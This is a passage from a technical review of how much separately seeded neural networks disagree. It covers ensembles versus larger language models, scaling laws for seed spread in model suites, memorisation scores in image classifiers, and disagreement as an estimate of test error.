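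Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can remove the peak. In the example with one feature, adding the squared weight to the training loss reduces the variance from infinity to 0.54. It also lowers the average prediction from 1, the value for an infinitely wide model, to 0.34, so the runs agree better partly because they all predict too little. In theory, a well-chosen penalty for regression models makes the test loss fall steadily as model size increases.

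How long a model trains also matters. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, analyse random-feature models that pass repeatedly over the same noise-free data. They split the expected loss of an average of E models into

shared error + (one model's error − shared error)/E,

where the shared error is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input. The squared disagreement between two models is twice the difference in brackets. When the number of parameters equals the number of examples, this difference eventually grows as the square root of training time, while the shared error stays bounded. Away from that size, the growth stops.

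Yang and colleagues also trained language models with 85 million parameters on 20 million tokens for 40 passes, with no weight penalty. The gap in loss between one model and an ensemble of unlimited size hardly changed over the first 1,000 steps (about six and a half passes) but had grown about tenfold by the end. Because the ensemble averaged the models' logits, this gap exactly equals the models' average KL divergence from their pooled prediction, so its growth shows that the runs moved apart as they kept training on the same text.

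### Language models trained on 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha, Liang and Hashimoto trained language models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, too many passes over the data or too many parameters raised the loss on new text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model.

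Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes separately for each size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, with 16 passes for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones. With these settings the loss fell steadily with size, following

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would then have a loss of 3.43 nats per token.

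Kim and colleagues also kept the model size at 300 million parameters and averaged the logits of more and more models trained with different seeds. The gap between the ensemble's loss and its limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K for K models, and three models together already had a loss below 3.43. Large ensembles generally did better when their members were trained with twice as many passes and half as much weight decay as was best for a single model. Finally, the researchers estimated the loss of an infinitely large ensemble at each model size, then extrapolated those estimates to infinite model size.

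| Recipe | What grows without limit | Fitted limit (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, tuned | Model size | 3.43 |
| 300M models, same settings as a single model | Number of models | 3.34 |
| 300M models, retuned for averaging | Number of models | 3.27 |
| Retuned models | Size and number | 3.17 |

### From the gain to the disagreement

Kim and colleagues also averaged logits, so their losses measure disagreement in the same way. A single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57 with the first settings and 3.71 with the retuned ones. Its average divergence from an unlimited pool is therefore about 0.23 and 0.44 nats per token, respectively. The weaker regularisation in the retuned settings made each model worse and pushed the models further apart, but it improved their average.

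The same reasoning applies at unlimited size. If 3.43 is the lowest loss an infinitely large single model can reach on these data, each member of the final recipe must have a loss of at least 3.43, while their pooled prediction has a loss of 3.17. The members' average divergence from the pooled prediction is then at least 0.26 nats per token, so greater capacity alone would not have made them agree.

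This conclusion depends on the fitted curves. The limit of 3.43 comes from fitting a formula with three free parameters to four model sizes. Refitting it with other seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02, far less than the 0.26 difference between the two limits, but this does not test whether the formula has the right shape. In the fit, the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model is only about 0.04 above the limit, so if the loss levels off more slowly than the formula predicts, the limit for single models could be well below 3.43. Kim and colleagues did not test how stable the two-stage estimate of 3.17 is, and they advise taking all these limits "with a grain of salt".

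The supposed limit of 3.43 for infinitely large networks is also specific to one training recipe. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding another regularisation method to strong weight decay lowered the loss further for models from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues themselves trained a 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text generated by the members of an eight-model ensemble, and its loss fell to 3.36. A network of that size can therefore compute a better function than the supposed limit allows, but ordinary training does not produce it.

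The final recipe gives its members less regularisation than the best single models get, so the 0.26 does not measure how much infinitely large models would disagree if each were tuned to do well alone. The 300-million-parameter models trained with single-model settings still disagreed by about 0.23. At 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size, the best ensemble was trained without halving the weight decay, so the two recipes are more similar there.

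Some of the evidence does not depend on extrapolation. Averaging five models raised mean accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks by 3.2 percentage points at 150 million parameters, 4.5 at 300 million, 4.4 at 600 million and 5.5 at 1.4 billion. Averaging would not have raised accuracy if the models had computed the same function, and the gain shows no sign of shrinking with model size. However, accuracy gains are only a rough guide to disagreement, and each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

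Kim and colleagues explain the gain with a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. If any one of several features is enough to fit most of the training examples, a single run tends to learn only one of them, and the random seed influences which one. An average of several runs can use them all. In an early experiment that fits this account, Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly as parts of a single network, and its loss was only 0.02 lower than that of one model. The joint network could compute the same functions as an ensemble of ten separately trained models, so the separate training seems to matter more than the added capacity.

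### More data

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to each recipe's best loss as the data grew. The fitted limits under unlimited data lie between 1.89 and 1.96 for the standard recipe, the tuned single model and the ensemble of large models. If the true limits are equal, averaging no longer helps once data are unlimited, so the members must agree, as the capacity hypothesis predicts when data are sufficient. The estimates are too rough to confirm this, because they are also consistent with averaging still reducing the loss by a few hundredths of a nat.

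Agreement would also come slowly, because the distance between each fitted loss and its limit is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.23 or −0.24. If the recipes share a limit and an exponent, halving the gap in loss between the single model and the ensemble takes about 19 times as much data. The gap of 0.26 nats at 200 million tokens would shrink to about 0.13 nats at 4 billion.

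### Ensembles or one larger model

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a single larger network can do what an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 image classifiers with one wider network on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label) of about 0.084. Both also outperformed a single ResNet-18 on much the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81, and 0.76 on a newer test set.

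For the Brier score, the gain from averaging equals the variance of the members' predictions. The small networks therefore disagreed most on images where a larger network would do better. This supports the capacity hypothesis because it suggests that much of their disagreement came from limited size. However, the wider network was four times as wide as a ResNet-18, so it had roughly four times as many parameters as the whole ensemble. Abe and colleagues also acknowledge that matching an ensemble with one model "is not always straightforward". Even a perfect match would not show that two of the wider networks agree with each other, since testing that would require averaging their predictions.

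Theoretical results for random-feature models favour a single large network over an ensemble. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* proves that, without a weight penalty, an infinite ensemble of models large enough to fit their data computes the same function as one infinitely wide model. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that, with the best weight penalty and a fixed total number of features, one model always has a lower expected error than several smaller ones. No ensemble of these models can do better than the infinitely wide one. In Kim and colleagues' fits, the limit for ensembles is below the limit for single models, which would be impossible if language models behaved this way. But language models learn their features, and separate runs can learn different ones.

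Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, answer Abe and colleagues' doubts. They trained language models on 25 million to 400 million tokens, tuned the learning rate and weight decay at each scale, and fitted a formula for the loss that includes the number of ensemble members. A formula that treated an ensemble as one model with the same total number of parameters fitted both their results and Kim and colleagues' much worse. A larger model overfits a fixed dataset sooner, while adding members usually reduces overfitting. On 100 million tokens, the best model size and number of passes over the data levelled off as the compute budget grew, and nearly all further computation went into more members.

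Yang and colleagues found larger gains. On 100 million tokens, four models together had a loss 0.12–0.20 nats lower than one larger model with the same total number of parameters. But these runs used no weight decay. Kim and colleagues found that larger models need more of it, so its absence probably put the larger models at a disadvantage.

Much of the dispute depends on how much computation is available per token of data. Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb implies that, with 100 million training tokens, a second model is worth training once the budget exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. DeepMind's 2022 recommendation of roughly 20 tokens per parameter would pair those tokens with a model of 5 million parameters, which would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations for one pass. The ensemble becomes the better choice only at about 7,000 times that budget. This may explain why one larger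 model usually beat the ensembles of public language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, since most of those models were trained on far more text.

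## Seed disagreement in language models of increasing size

Developers usually train a large language model only once because each run is expensive, but researchers need several runs at every size to measure how disagreement between seeds changes with size. A few groups have released such sets of models, mostly trained on far more text than the models in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

### Suites of retrained models

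The PolyPythias suite, from van der Wal and colleagues, provides ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Each run trains on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a curated collection of English documents. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the documents. Because the training program shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, different runs train on different sequences, not just the same ones in a different order. All other settings stay the same.

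For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, on 25 versions of the training data. They used three seeds for each combination, giving 1,050 models, and planned to train each on 100 tokens per parameter. Only the largest size has three complete runs for every version of the data. At smaller sizes the second and third runs could stop early, so some comparisons use checkpoints from before the planned end of training.

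Delphi has models trained from three seeds at each of eleven sizes, up to 9.7 billion parameters. Its training data grow with model size, from 1.2 billion to 160 billion tokens. PolyPythias keeps the data fixed but stops at 410 million parameters. Another group trained ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but those checkpoints are not public.

### Four phases of training

Fehlauer and colleagues took five seeds at each PolyPythias size and followed them from step 0 to step 128,000. At each checkpoint they computed the KL divergence between different seeds' next-token predictions, averaged over 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile. Disagreement went through four phases:

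| Training steps | Disagreement between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Close to each token's overall frequency |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Start to depend on context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models | Make more use of distant context |

The smallest models hardly reconverge. At the end of training, models with different seeds are about as far apart as they were with random weights. They initially agreed fairly well only because they all gave every token nearly the same probability.

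Models can move apart in the third phase even though their losses keep falling. Suppose a word has an overall frequency of 10% but a true probability of 90% in two equally common kinds of context, A and B. Two models that predict 10% in both contexts agree with each other, and each has an excess loss of 1.76 nats. If one model then learns the right probability in A and the other learns it in B, each model's average excess loss halves to 0.88 nats, but their disagreement rises from 0 to 1.76 nats. It returns to zero only when both models have learned the right probability in both contexts.

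Fehlauer and colleagues note that the last phase begins at about the time induction heads form. These attention heads help a model continue patterns from earlier in the text, and the researchers suggest that they may also stabilise training. However, the learning rate in these runs rises until roughly the same point, and the researchers acknowledge that this warm-up may have affected the early phases. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that induction heads cause the last phase.

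Agreement between seeds on multiple-choice answers also peaks early. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Cohen's kappa between seeds reached about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect that the early peak came from models choosing the same wrong default answers. Over the rest of training, each run's answers kept getting closer to its own final answers but no closer to those of other seeds.

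Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found that a model's outputs settle while its weights keep changing. Late in the training of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the squared distance its weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The KL divergence from its earlier outputs grew as the number of steps to the power 0.15, so ten times as many steps increased it by a factor of only 1.4. At the end of training, the KL divergence between models of this size with different seeds was about 0.1 bits per byte. For comparison, it was 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte between Pythia models of different sizes, and had a median of 0.40 between various base models and their fine-tuned versions.

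### Rare words and content words

Fehlauer and colleagues also grouped contexts by how common the actual next token was. The models' predictions diverged little in the third phase and ended close together when the token was common, but they diverged sharply and ended further apart than before training when it was rare.

Models trained from different seeds also agreed more before function words, such as "the" and "of", than before nouns, verbs and adjectives. Most function words are common, so this pattern overlaps with the effect of word frequency, but a regression that included both frequency and word class supported the main results.

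Agreement changed less gradually with surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the fully trained model gave a token. The models agreed strongly on tokens with very low surprisal, but agreement varied little from 1 bit to more than 8 bits. Agreement therefore seems to depend more on whether a token is almost certain than on how surprising it is.

The evaluation set has 4,662 tokens, or roughly 3,500 English words, which is small for such comparisons, and splitting it into groups leaves even fewer tokens in each. However, Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar overall pattern on a grammar test, and they saw the late rise and slow fall in a separate set of models that fill in hidden words.

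### Runs with loss spikes

One of Fehlauer and colleagues' five seeds is also unusual at the largest size, 410 million parameters. The training loss suddenly jumped in two of the ten runs of that size, seeds 3 and 4. Van der Wal and colleagues classified only these two runs in the suite as outliers, because their benchmark accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Fehlauer and colleagues used seed 3, which appears in four of the ten possible pairs of their seeds, so they may have underestimated how well normal runs of this size agree.

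Van der Wal and colleagues traced what went wrong by assigning each checkpoint to one of five states based on statistics of its weights. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers entered one state too early and later went back to a previous one. The outliers began to deviate long before their benchmark scores fell, but the states did not reliably predict a run's final score until at least step 120,000 of 143,000.

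Kishino and colleagues left out both outliers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded every PolyPythias run whose loss on recent text was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median for its size. That left eight of the ten runs at 410 million parameters and six at 14 million.

### The spread law

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement by the spread, the part of the loss that pooling removes. A small ensemble underestimates the spread of an unlimited one. With three members, for example, the measured value is about two-thirds of the full value, so they multiplied it by 1.5. They then fitted a power law to each family of models:

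spread = constant × N^−γ.

Besides models that differ only in seed, they paired models of similar size from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations of Alibaba's open models that also differ in training data and recipe. They also trained their own small models, which predict text one byte at a time. In the table, C4 is a collection of cleaned web text, and Dolma is a mixture of web text, books, code and other sources.

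| Models compared | Parameters | Exponent γ | Fall in spread with ten times the parameters | Growth needed to halve the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia seeds | 14M–405M | 0.138 | 27% | 150 times |
| DataDecide seeds, C4 | 76M–1.3B | 0.162 | 31% | 72 times |
| DataDecide seeds, Dolma | 190M–1.3B | 0.152 | 30% | 96 times |
| Delphi seeds | 447M–9.7B | 0.200 | 37% | 32 times |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.5B–15B | 0.118 | 24% | 360 times |
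| Byte-level seeds | 0.9M–170M | 0.082 | 17% | 4,700 times |

Disagreement fell slowly with size in every family. In Delphi, the spread dropped from 0.0309 to 0.0162 nats per byte as the models grew 22-fold. In Pythia, it dropped from 0.0471 to 0.0297 as the models grew 29-fold. The larger models that reconverge in Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments are therefore still far from agreement.

The spread for the largest of these Pythia models is 0.0297 nats per byte. When two predictions are close, the KL divergence between them is about twice the spread, so this corresponds to a divergence of about 0.09 bits per byte. That is close to the 0.1 that Kishino and colleagues measured on different text with a different method.

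The exponents are less certain than the decline. Including the excluded runs raises Pythia's exponent to 0.169, which would reduce the growth in model size needed to halve the spread from 150-fold to about 60-fold. Leaving out one size at a time gives exponents from 0.118 to 0.158, which correspond to about 360-fold and 80-fold growth. The DataDecide fit on C4 omits the two smallest models, and the spread did not fall between those two.

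None of the seed families in the table covers much more than a factor of 200 in size, and Pythia and Delphi each cover less than a factor of 30. Over such ranges, a power law can look much like a curve that eventually levels off. Two older Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters each, trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, provide a rough check beyond the fitted range. Their spread is 0.0239, while the Pythia law predicts 0.0207.

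### Shared error falls faster

Pooling doesn't remove the errors that all the members share. In Delphi, using Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' central estimate of the irreducible loss, the excess loss from these shared errors fell by 64%, from 0.317 nats per byte for the smallest model to 0.113 for the largest. Disagreement between the members fell by only 48%, so its share of the excess loss rose from 8.9% to 12.6%.

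The same thing happened in all six families. In the fits for Delphi, the shared error falls as N^−0.326 and the spread as N^−0.200, so the ratio of spread to shared error rises by about a third with each tenfold increase in size.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but the two parts plausibly respond differently to size. Some patterns in text are too complex for any model of a given size to learn, so every seed misses them, and a larger model can correct the error in every run. A model of that size can learn other patterns, but a run may learn them well or badly depending on its seed. Extra capacity makes more patterns learnable, so it can turn some shared errors into disagreements before it removes them. The example with contexts A and B shows the same process during training.

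How fast disagreement's share of the excess loss grows depends on the irreducible loss. For Delphi, the share grows from 7.6% to 8.7% at the low end of the estimated range and from 9.3% to 14.4% at the high end. The trend would reverse if the irreducible loss were below about 0.20 nats per byte, which is outside the range. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the central estimate to extrapolate to a trillion parameters and project shares of 13% to 33% across the families. Most of the excess loss would still be common to both seeds, so they would be much closer to each other than to the true distribution.

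### Difficult tokens, specialised text and longer context

To find where the slow decline comes from, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divided tokens into six groups by difficulty, measured by the uncertainty of a separate 7-billion-parameter model. The groups stayed the same for every Pythia size, so a token could not move to an easier group because larger models predicted it better. As model size increased, the spread fell quickly on easy tokens and slowly on difficult ones.

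Average disagreement then falls more slowly as the easy disagreements disappear. Suppose easy and difficult tokens each contribute half of the spread at some size, and the easy tokens' contribution falls as N^−0.5 while the difficult tokens' falls as N^−0.05. The first tenfold increase in size lowers the total by 40%. The second lowers it by 26%, and difficult tokens then account for 89% of what remains. If real models behave like this, a power law fitted to small models will overestimate how well large ones agree.

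The spread also declined slowly on specialised material, where it was higher than on ordinary web text. The decline followed an approximate power law, with a slope that depended on the material.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested predictions for the same 16,384 tokens from books while varying how much of the preceding text the models could use. The spread in predictions fell substantially over roughly the first 16 tokens of context, then changed little, even when the Qwen models could use 32,768 tokens. In the largest DataDecide model trained on C4, it rose slightly. Extra context supplies more evidence about the next token, but it also gives separately trained models more information to process differently.

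Disagreement between seeds also helps predict error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured error in each context as the distance between the smaller models' predictions and those of a stronger model, which stood in for the true distribution. For the largest Delphi models, disagreement explained 35% of the variation in this error, while a single model's own uncertainty explained 12%. But in the byte-level models, a single model's uncertainty predicted error better than disagreement did at every size.

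### Runs that branch late

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used their byte-level models to find out when disagreement becomes fixed. They copied a partly trained model and continued training the copy on the same remaining data in a different order. They then compared the spread between the two finished models with the spread between fully independent runs. If the runs share the first b units of a training run of length T,

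share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

Sharing the first 0.5% of training removes about 8% of the spread, and sharing the first half removes about 63%. The formula fails when runs share nearly all of their training. It gives a reduction of 86% for runs that share all of it, but the reduction should be 100% because the models are identical.

Early training therefore strongly influences which function a run learns, as in Kwok and colleagues' perturbation experiments, but two models can still diverge considerably in the remaining steps. When runs branched 62.5% of the way through training, the spread between them hardly depended on model size, with an exponent of 0.039 compared with 0.134 for independent runs. After a late branch, larger models kept a larger share of the disagreement seen between independent runs. This difference between sizes is tentative because each size had only one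 original run and one copy per branching point.

Disagreement also fell when the copies could change less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze a model at the same late branching point and trained only small sets of added weights, a common form of fine-tuning called LoRA that takes relatively little compute. The spread between copies trained this way was a quarter to a half of the spread between copies in which all the weights continued to be trained.

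### Why the decline is slower than 1/n

For small differences between models, the spread is proportional to the variance of their predictions. If that variance falls as 1/n and depth is fixed, the spread should fall as about N^−0.5, so quadrupling the parameters would halve it. Over Delphi's range of sizes, the spread would then have dropped by 79%, but it dropped by 48%.

Data order, which the 1/n law does not cover, cannot explain the slow decline in spread in these models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained byte-level models on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. The exponent of the decline was 0.127, about the same as the 0.134 for runs that differed in both starting weights and data order. Varying the data order as well raised the spread by only about 4%.

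Every Pythia model trains for the same number of steps on the same amount of text, so longer training of larger models does not fully explain how seed disagreement changes with size either. In the byte-level models, data beyond about 25 bytes per parameter had little effect on the spread.

Depth probably explains part of the gap. In the byte-level models, the number of layers is always the width n divided by 32, so the parameter count grows as n³. A variance proportional to 1/n would then give an exponent of 0.33 rather than 0.5. If finite-width effects depend on the ratio of depth to width, as Roberts, Yaida and Hanin find, the disagreement they cause should not decline with size, because that ratio is constant in these models. The measured exponents lie between these two predictions, 0 and 0.33.

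But depth cannot be the whole explanation. The three smallest Pythia models all have six layers, with widths of 128, 256 and 512. The 1/n law predicts that the spread will fall by 75% from the narrowest to the widest, but it fell by 10%. Bordelon and Pehlevan expect the leading-order theory to fail for narrow models like these, trained on a number of tokens far larger than their width. Vyas and colleagues likewise found that the losses of language models departed from the 1/n law late in training.

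A more direct explanation of the data comes from the difficult tokens. The 1/n law assumes that a network is already close to its infinite-width limit, so a little more width only averages out noise. A language model of practical size is still learning new patterns as it grows, and models trained from different seeds can disagree on each new pattern. That would explain why disagreement persists mainly on difficult tokens, but nobody has derived the observed exponents from it.

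### Benchmark scores and perplexity

Two runs can also have almost the same loss and clearly different abilities. *Physics of Language Models* reports eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is the exponential of the average log loss, stayed relatively stable across seeds, and so did scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. Scores on other benchmarks varied much more:

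| Benchmark | Task | Largest variation across seeds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 3 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 4 |
| SWDE | Extracting facts from web pages | 8 |
| FDA | Extracting facts from regulatory documents | 9 |

Average loss can hide such differences because a benchmark may test a skill that ordinary text rarely requires. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on copying a fact from earlier in a document. If one run gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average losses differ by only 0.0002 nats. On a benchmark made up only of such tokens, the first run would succeed almost every time and the second would usually fail.

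Some of the variation is probably noise from the particular questions in each test, as it was for image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Scoring each answer as right or wrong adds to this noise, because a tiny change in probability can change the model's answer when two options are close. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points between seeds on most tasks for some of their 1-billion-parameter models. When they used small models to predict which training data would work best at that size, replacing accuracy with the probabilities the models gave to the answers improved predictions on five of ten benchmarks.

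## Atypical and memorised examples on which runs keep disagreeing

Runs with a low average rate of disagreement may differ slightly on all examples or greatly on a few. Language models tend towards the second pattern, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement was weakest on rare tokens. Researchers can study this more closely in image classifiers, because they can train a small one thousands of times and count how many runs misclassify each image.

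Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels. On 95% of examples a run errs with a probability of 0.5%, and on the other 5% it errs with a probability of 30%. Two independent runs disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p) if each errs with probability p. That is 1% for the common examples and 42% for the rare ones. Overall, the runs disagree on

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 42% ≈ 3%

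of examples, and the rare group supplies about two-thirds of that. For someone whose case belongs to the rare group, the relevant figure is 42%.

### Memorisation and consistency scores

A model has memorised an example if it gets that example right only because the example was in its training data. Feldman turned this idea into a number in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). The memorisation score of a training example is

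P(correct, trained with the example) − P(correct, trained without it),

where the probabilities are taken over the random choices in training. If 98% of runs correctly label a photograph of a bee after training on it, but only 20% do so without it, its score is 0.78. A typical bee, which nearly every run recognises either way, scores close to 0.

The consistency score, or C-score, uses only the second of these probabilities. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (2020) defines the score as the chance that a network correctly predicts an example left out of training, averaged over training sets of different sizes. Large networks usually fit all their training examples, so the first probability is nearly 1. At a fixed training-set size, the memorisation score is therefore about 1 minus the C-score.

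If a fraction c of runs get a left-out example right, the probability that exactly one of two runs does so is 2c(1 − c), which is 0.32 for the bee. This probability peaks at 0.5 when c is 0.5 and is zero when c is 0 or 1, so runs differ most on examples with intermediate scores. When a score is close to 1, nearly all runs get the left-out example wrong, and they may all give the same wrong answer.

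### Why rare cases need memorising

Feldman's long-tail argument explains why an accurate model might have to memorise. Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, a large share of them rare, and assumes that a model can predict a subpopulation well only after seeing a member of it.

Suppose 10,000 rare subpopulations each make up one example in 50,000, so together they account for 20% of all data. A training set of 50,000 examples will contain exactly one member of about 3,700 of them. Those 3,700 subpopulations supply about 7.4% of new data. A learner that discards one-off examples as probable mistakes has to guess on that 7.4%, whereas one that memorises their labels can apply them to new members of the same subpopulations. The learner can't distinguish useful one-off examples from mislabelled ones, so it has to memorise both.

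About 3,700 other subpopulations have no members in the training set. Nothing in the data directly determines the answers for them, so runs with different seeds can disagree at any model size.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that the settings in which theorists have proved memorisation necessary may not resemble typical datasets, and that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising also helps by letting a model combine features it memorised from rare examples.

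### Testing the argument on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for evidence in real datasets. They trained each network on a random 70% of the training set, so each example was present in about 70% of the runs and absent from the rest. This let them score every example from the same runs, whereas leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of runs. They used 4,000 runs each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and 2,000 for ImageNet.

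About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random examples. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

Feldman and Zhang also estimated how much each training example raised the chance of a correct answer on each test example, which they called its influence. They then searched for pairs of training and test examples from the same class where the influence was at least 0.15 and the training example's memorisation score was at least 0.25.

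| Dataset | Pairs found | Test examples involved | Share of test set | Test examples that depend on one training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of these test examples depended on a single training example, as the long-tail argument predicts. When Feldman and Zhang retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training examples in these pairs, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

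Part of the effect comes from near-duplicates in the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-identical images or photographs from one series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar subjects in unrelated photographs.

A training procedure can determine quite reliably which examples are hard, even if single runs give different answers on them. Two separate batches of 2,000 CIFAR-100 runs produced 1,095 and 1,062 influential pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other. Networks of other designs memorised similar sets of examples, particularly when their accuracy was similar.

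### Nearly independent errors

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tracked individual test images across 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10. One image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two outcomes were independent, both images would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Only five pairs of images in the test set departed from independence by more than 2%. Because outcomes on different images are nearly independent, a run's above-average accuracy on one half of the test images does not carry over to the other half.

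With independent errors, each test image behaves like a coin with its own bias. If a fraction ε of runs get an image wrong, the variance of test accuracy is

(sum of ε(1 − ε) over all images)/n²,

where n is the number of test images. For runs of 64 passes over the data, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and Jordan measured 0.149. The formula fails for short runs. After four passes it predicts 0.22 points, but the actual value was 0.56, because some of those networks really were better than others.

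These figures also show how concentrated the disagreement is. A standard deviation of 0.145 points over 10,000 images means that ε(1 − ε) averages about 0.021. The average would be 0.053 if every image had the mean error rate of 5.6%. Nearly every run must therefore classify many of the images correctly, while most runs get some others wrong. Given two runs, exactly one is right on about 4.2% of images.

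### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two runs usually disagree on about as many test examples as each gets wrong, although they could disagree on up to twice as many. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When only the starting weights differed, the networks misclassified 33.7% of test images and disagreed on 30.7%. When only the data order differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. Training the two networks on separate sets of images raised disagreement only to 35.4%. Disagreement also followed the small changes in error that came from varying width, depth and batch size.

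Jiang and colleagues explain this by treating the runs as voters. The votes are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the images that 30% of runs call a cat really are cats. With two labels, A and B, take all the inputs on which a fraction q of runs vote for A. Two runs disagree on such an input with a probability of 2q(1 − q). If the votes are calibrated, a fraction q of these inputs belong to A, and a run gets each of them wrong with a probability of 1 − q. The rest belong to B, and a run gets each of those wrong with a probability of q. The error rate is therefore

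q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

which equals the disagreement rate. The equality holds for each group of inputs with the same q, and so for all inputs together, but it need not hold for any single input.

The invented example with common and rare inputs does not meet this condition. On every input, most runs are right, so the average error is 2.0% although disagreement is 3.0%. If the minority were right on 30% of the rare inputs and 0.5% of the common ones, the votes would be calibrated and the average error would also be 3.0%.

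Jordan uses the same condition to show that some variance between runs is unavoidable. On an input with a vote of q, the variance in whether a run is right is q(1 − q), half the error rate. With two labels and n test examples, the variance of test accuracy must therefore average at least

error rate/(2n).

Jordan split CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups in 511 ways, and this formula predicted the variance with an R² of 0.996. If votes are calibrated, runs that make errors can't all give the same answers. Researchers have observed calibration in neural networks, but other models can lack it. Repeated runs of a regularised linear classifier on CIFAR-10 varied by less than 0.01 points in accuracy because they reached the same solution and made the same mistakes.

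Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between error and disagreement is at most a measure of how badly calibrated the votes are. Checking that measure on new data requires labels, which removes the method's main attraction. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, add that calibration can worsen as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of error would be most useful. Disagreement also failed to match error after some changes of data, such as when pretrained networks learned from photographs and then classified cartoons or sketches.

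### What this implies for larger networks

If disagreement equals test error, larger networks agree more only as they become more accurate. Cutting test error from 10% to 5% would also cut disagreement from 10% to 5%.

The relation cannot hold at the optimum if the labels are partly random. Suppose 70% of some indistinguishable images carry label A and 30% carry label B. If every run has found the best classifier, they all answer A, so they never disagree but are wrong on 30% of these images. If the runs were calibrated, 70% of them would answer A and 30% would answer B, and error and disagreement would both be 42% on average. Calibrated votes on such images are thus a sign that the runs have not reached the optimum. On benchmarks with few random labels, error and disagreement can approach zero together.

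Accuracy alone does not determine how much runs vary. Jordan separately tested two changes that each lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 87.5%: removing 80% of the training images, and training without random alterations to the images. The second change produced 3.5 times as much variance between runs as the first. Averaging the outputs of many networks gave 91.2% accuracy with the second change, compared with 89.8% with the first. For models that predict numbers, Eaton and colleagues' bound allows runs to agree closely even when their error is high.

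### Memorisation as image classifiers grow

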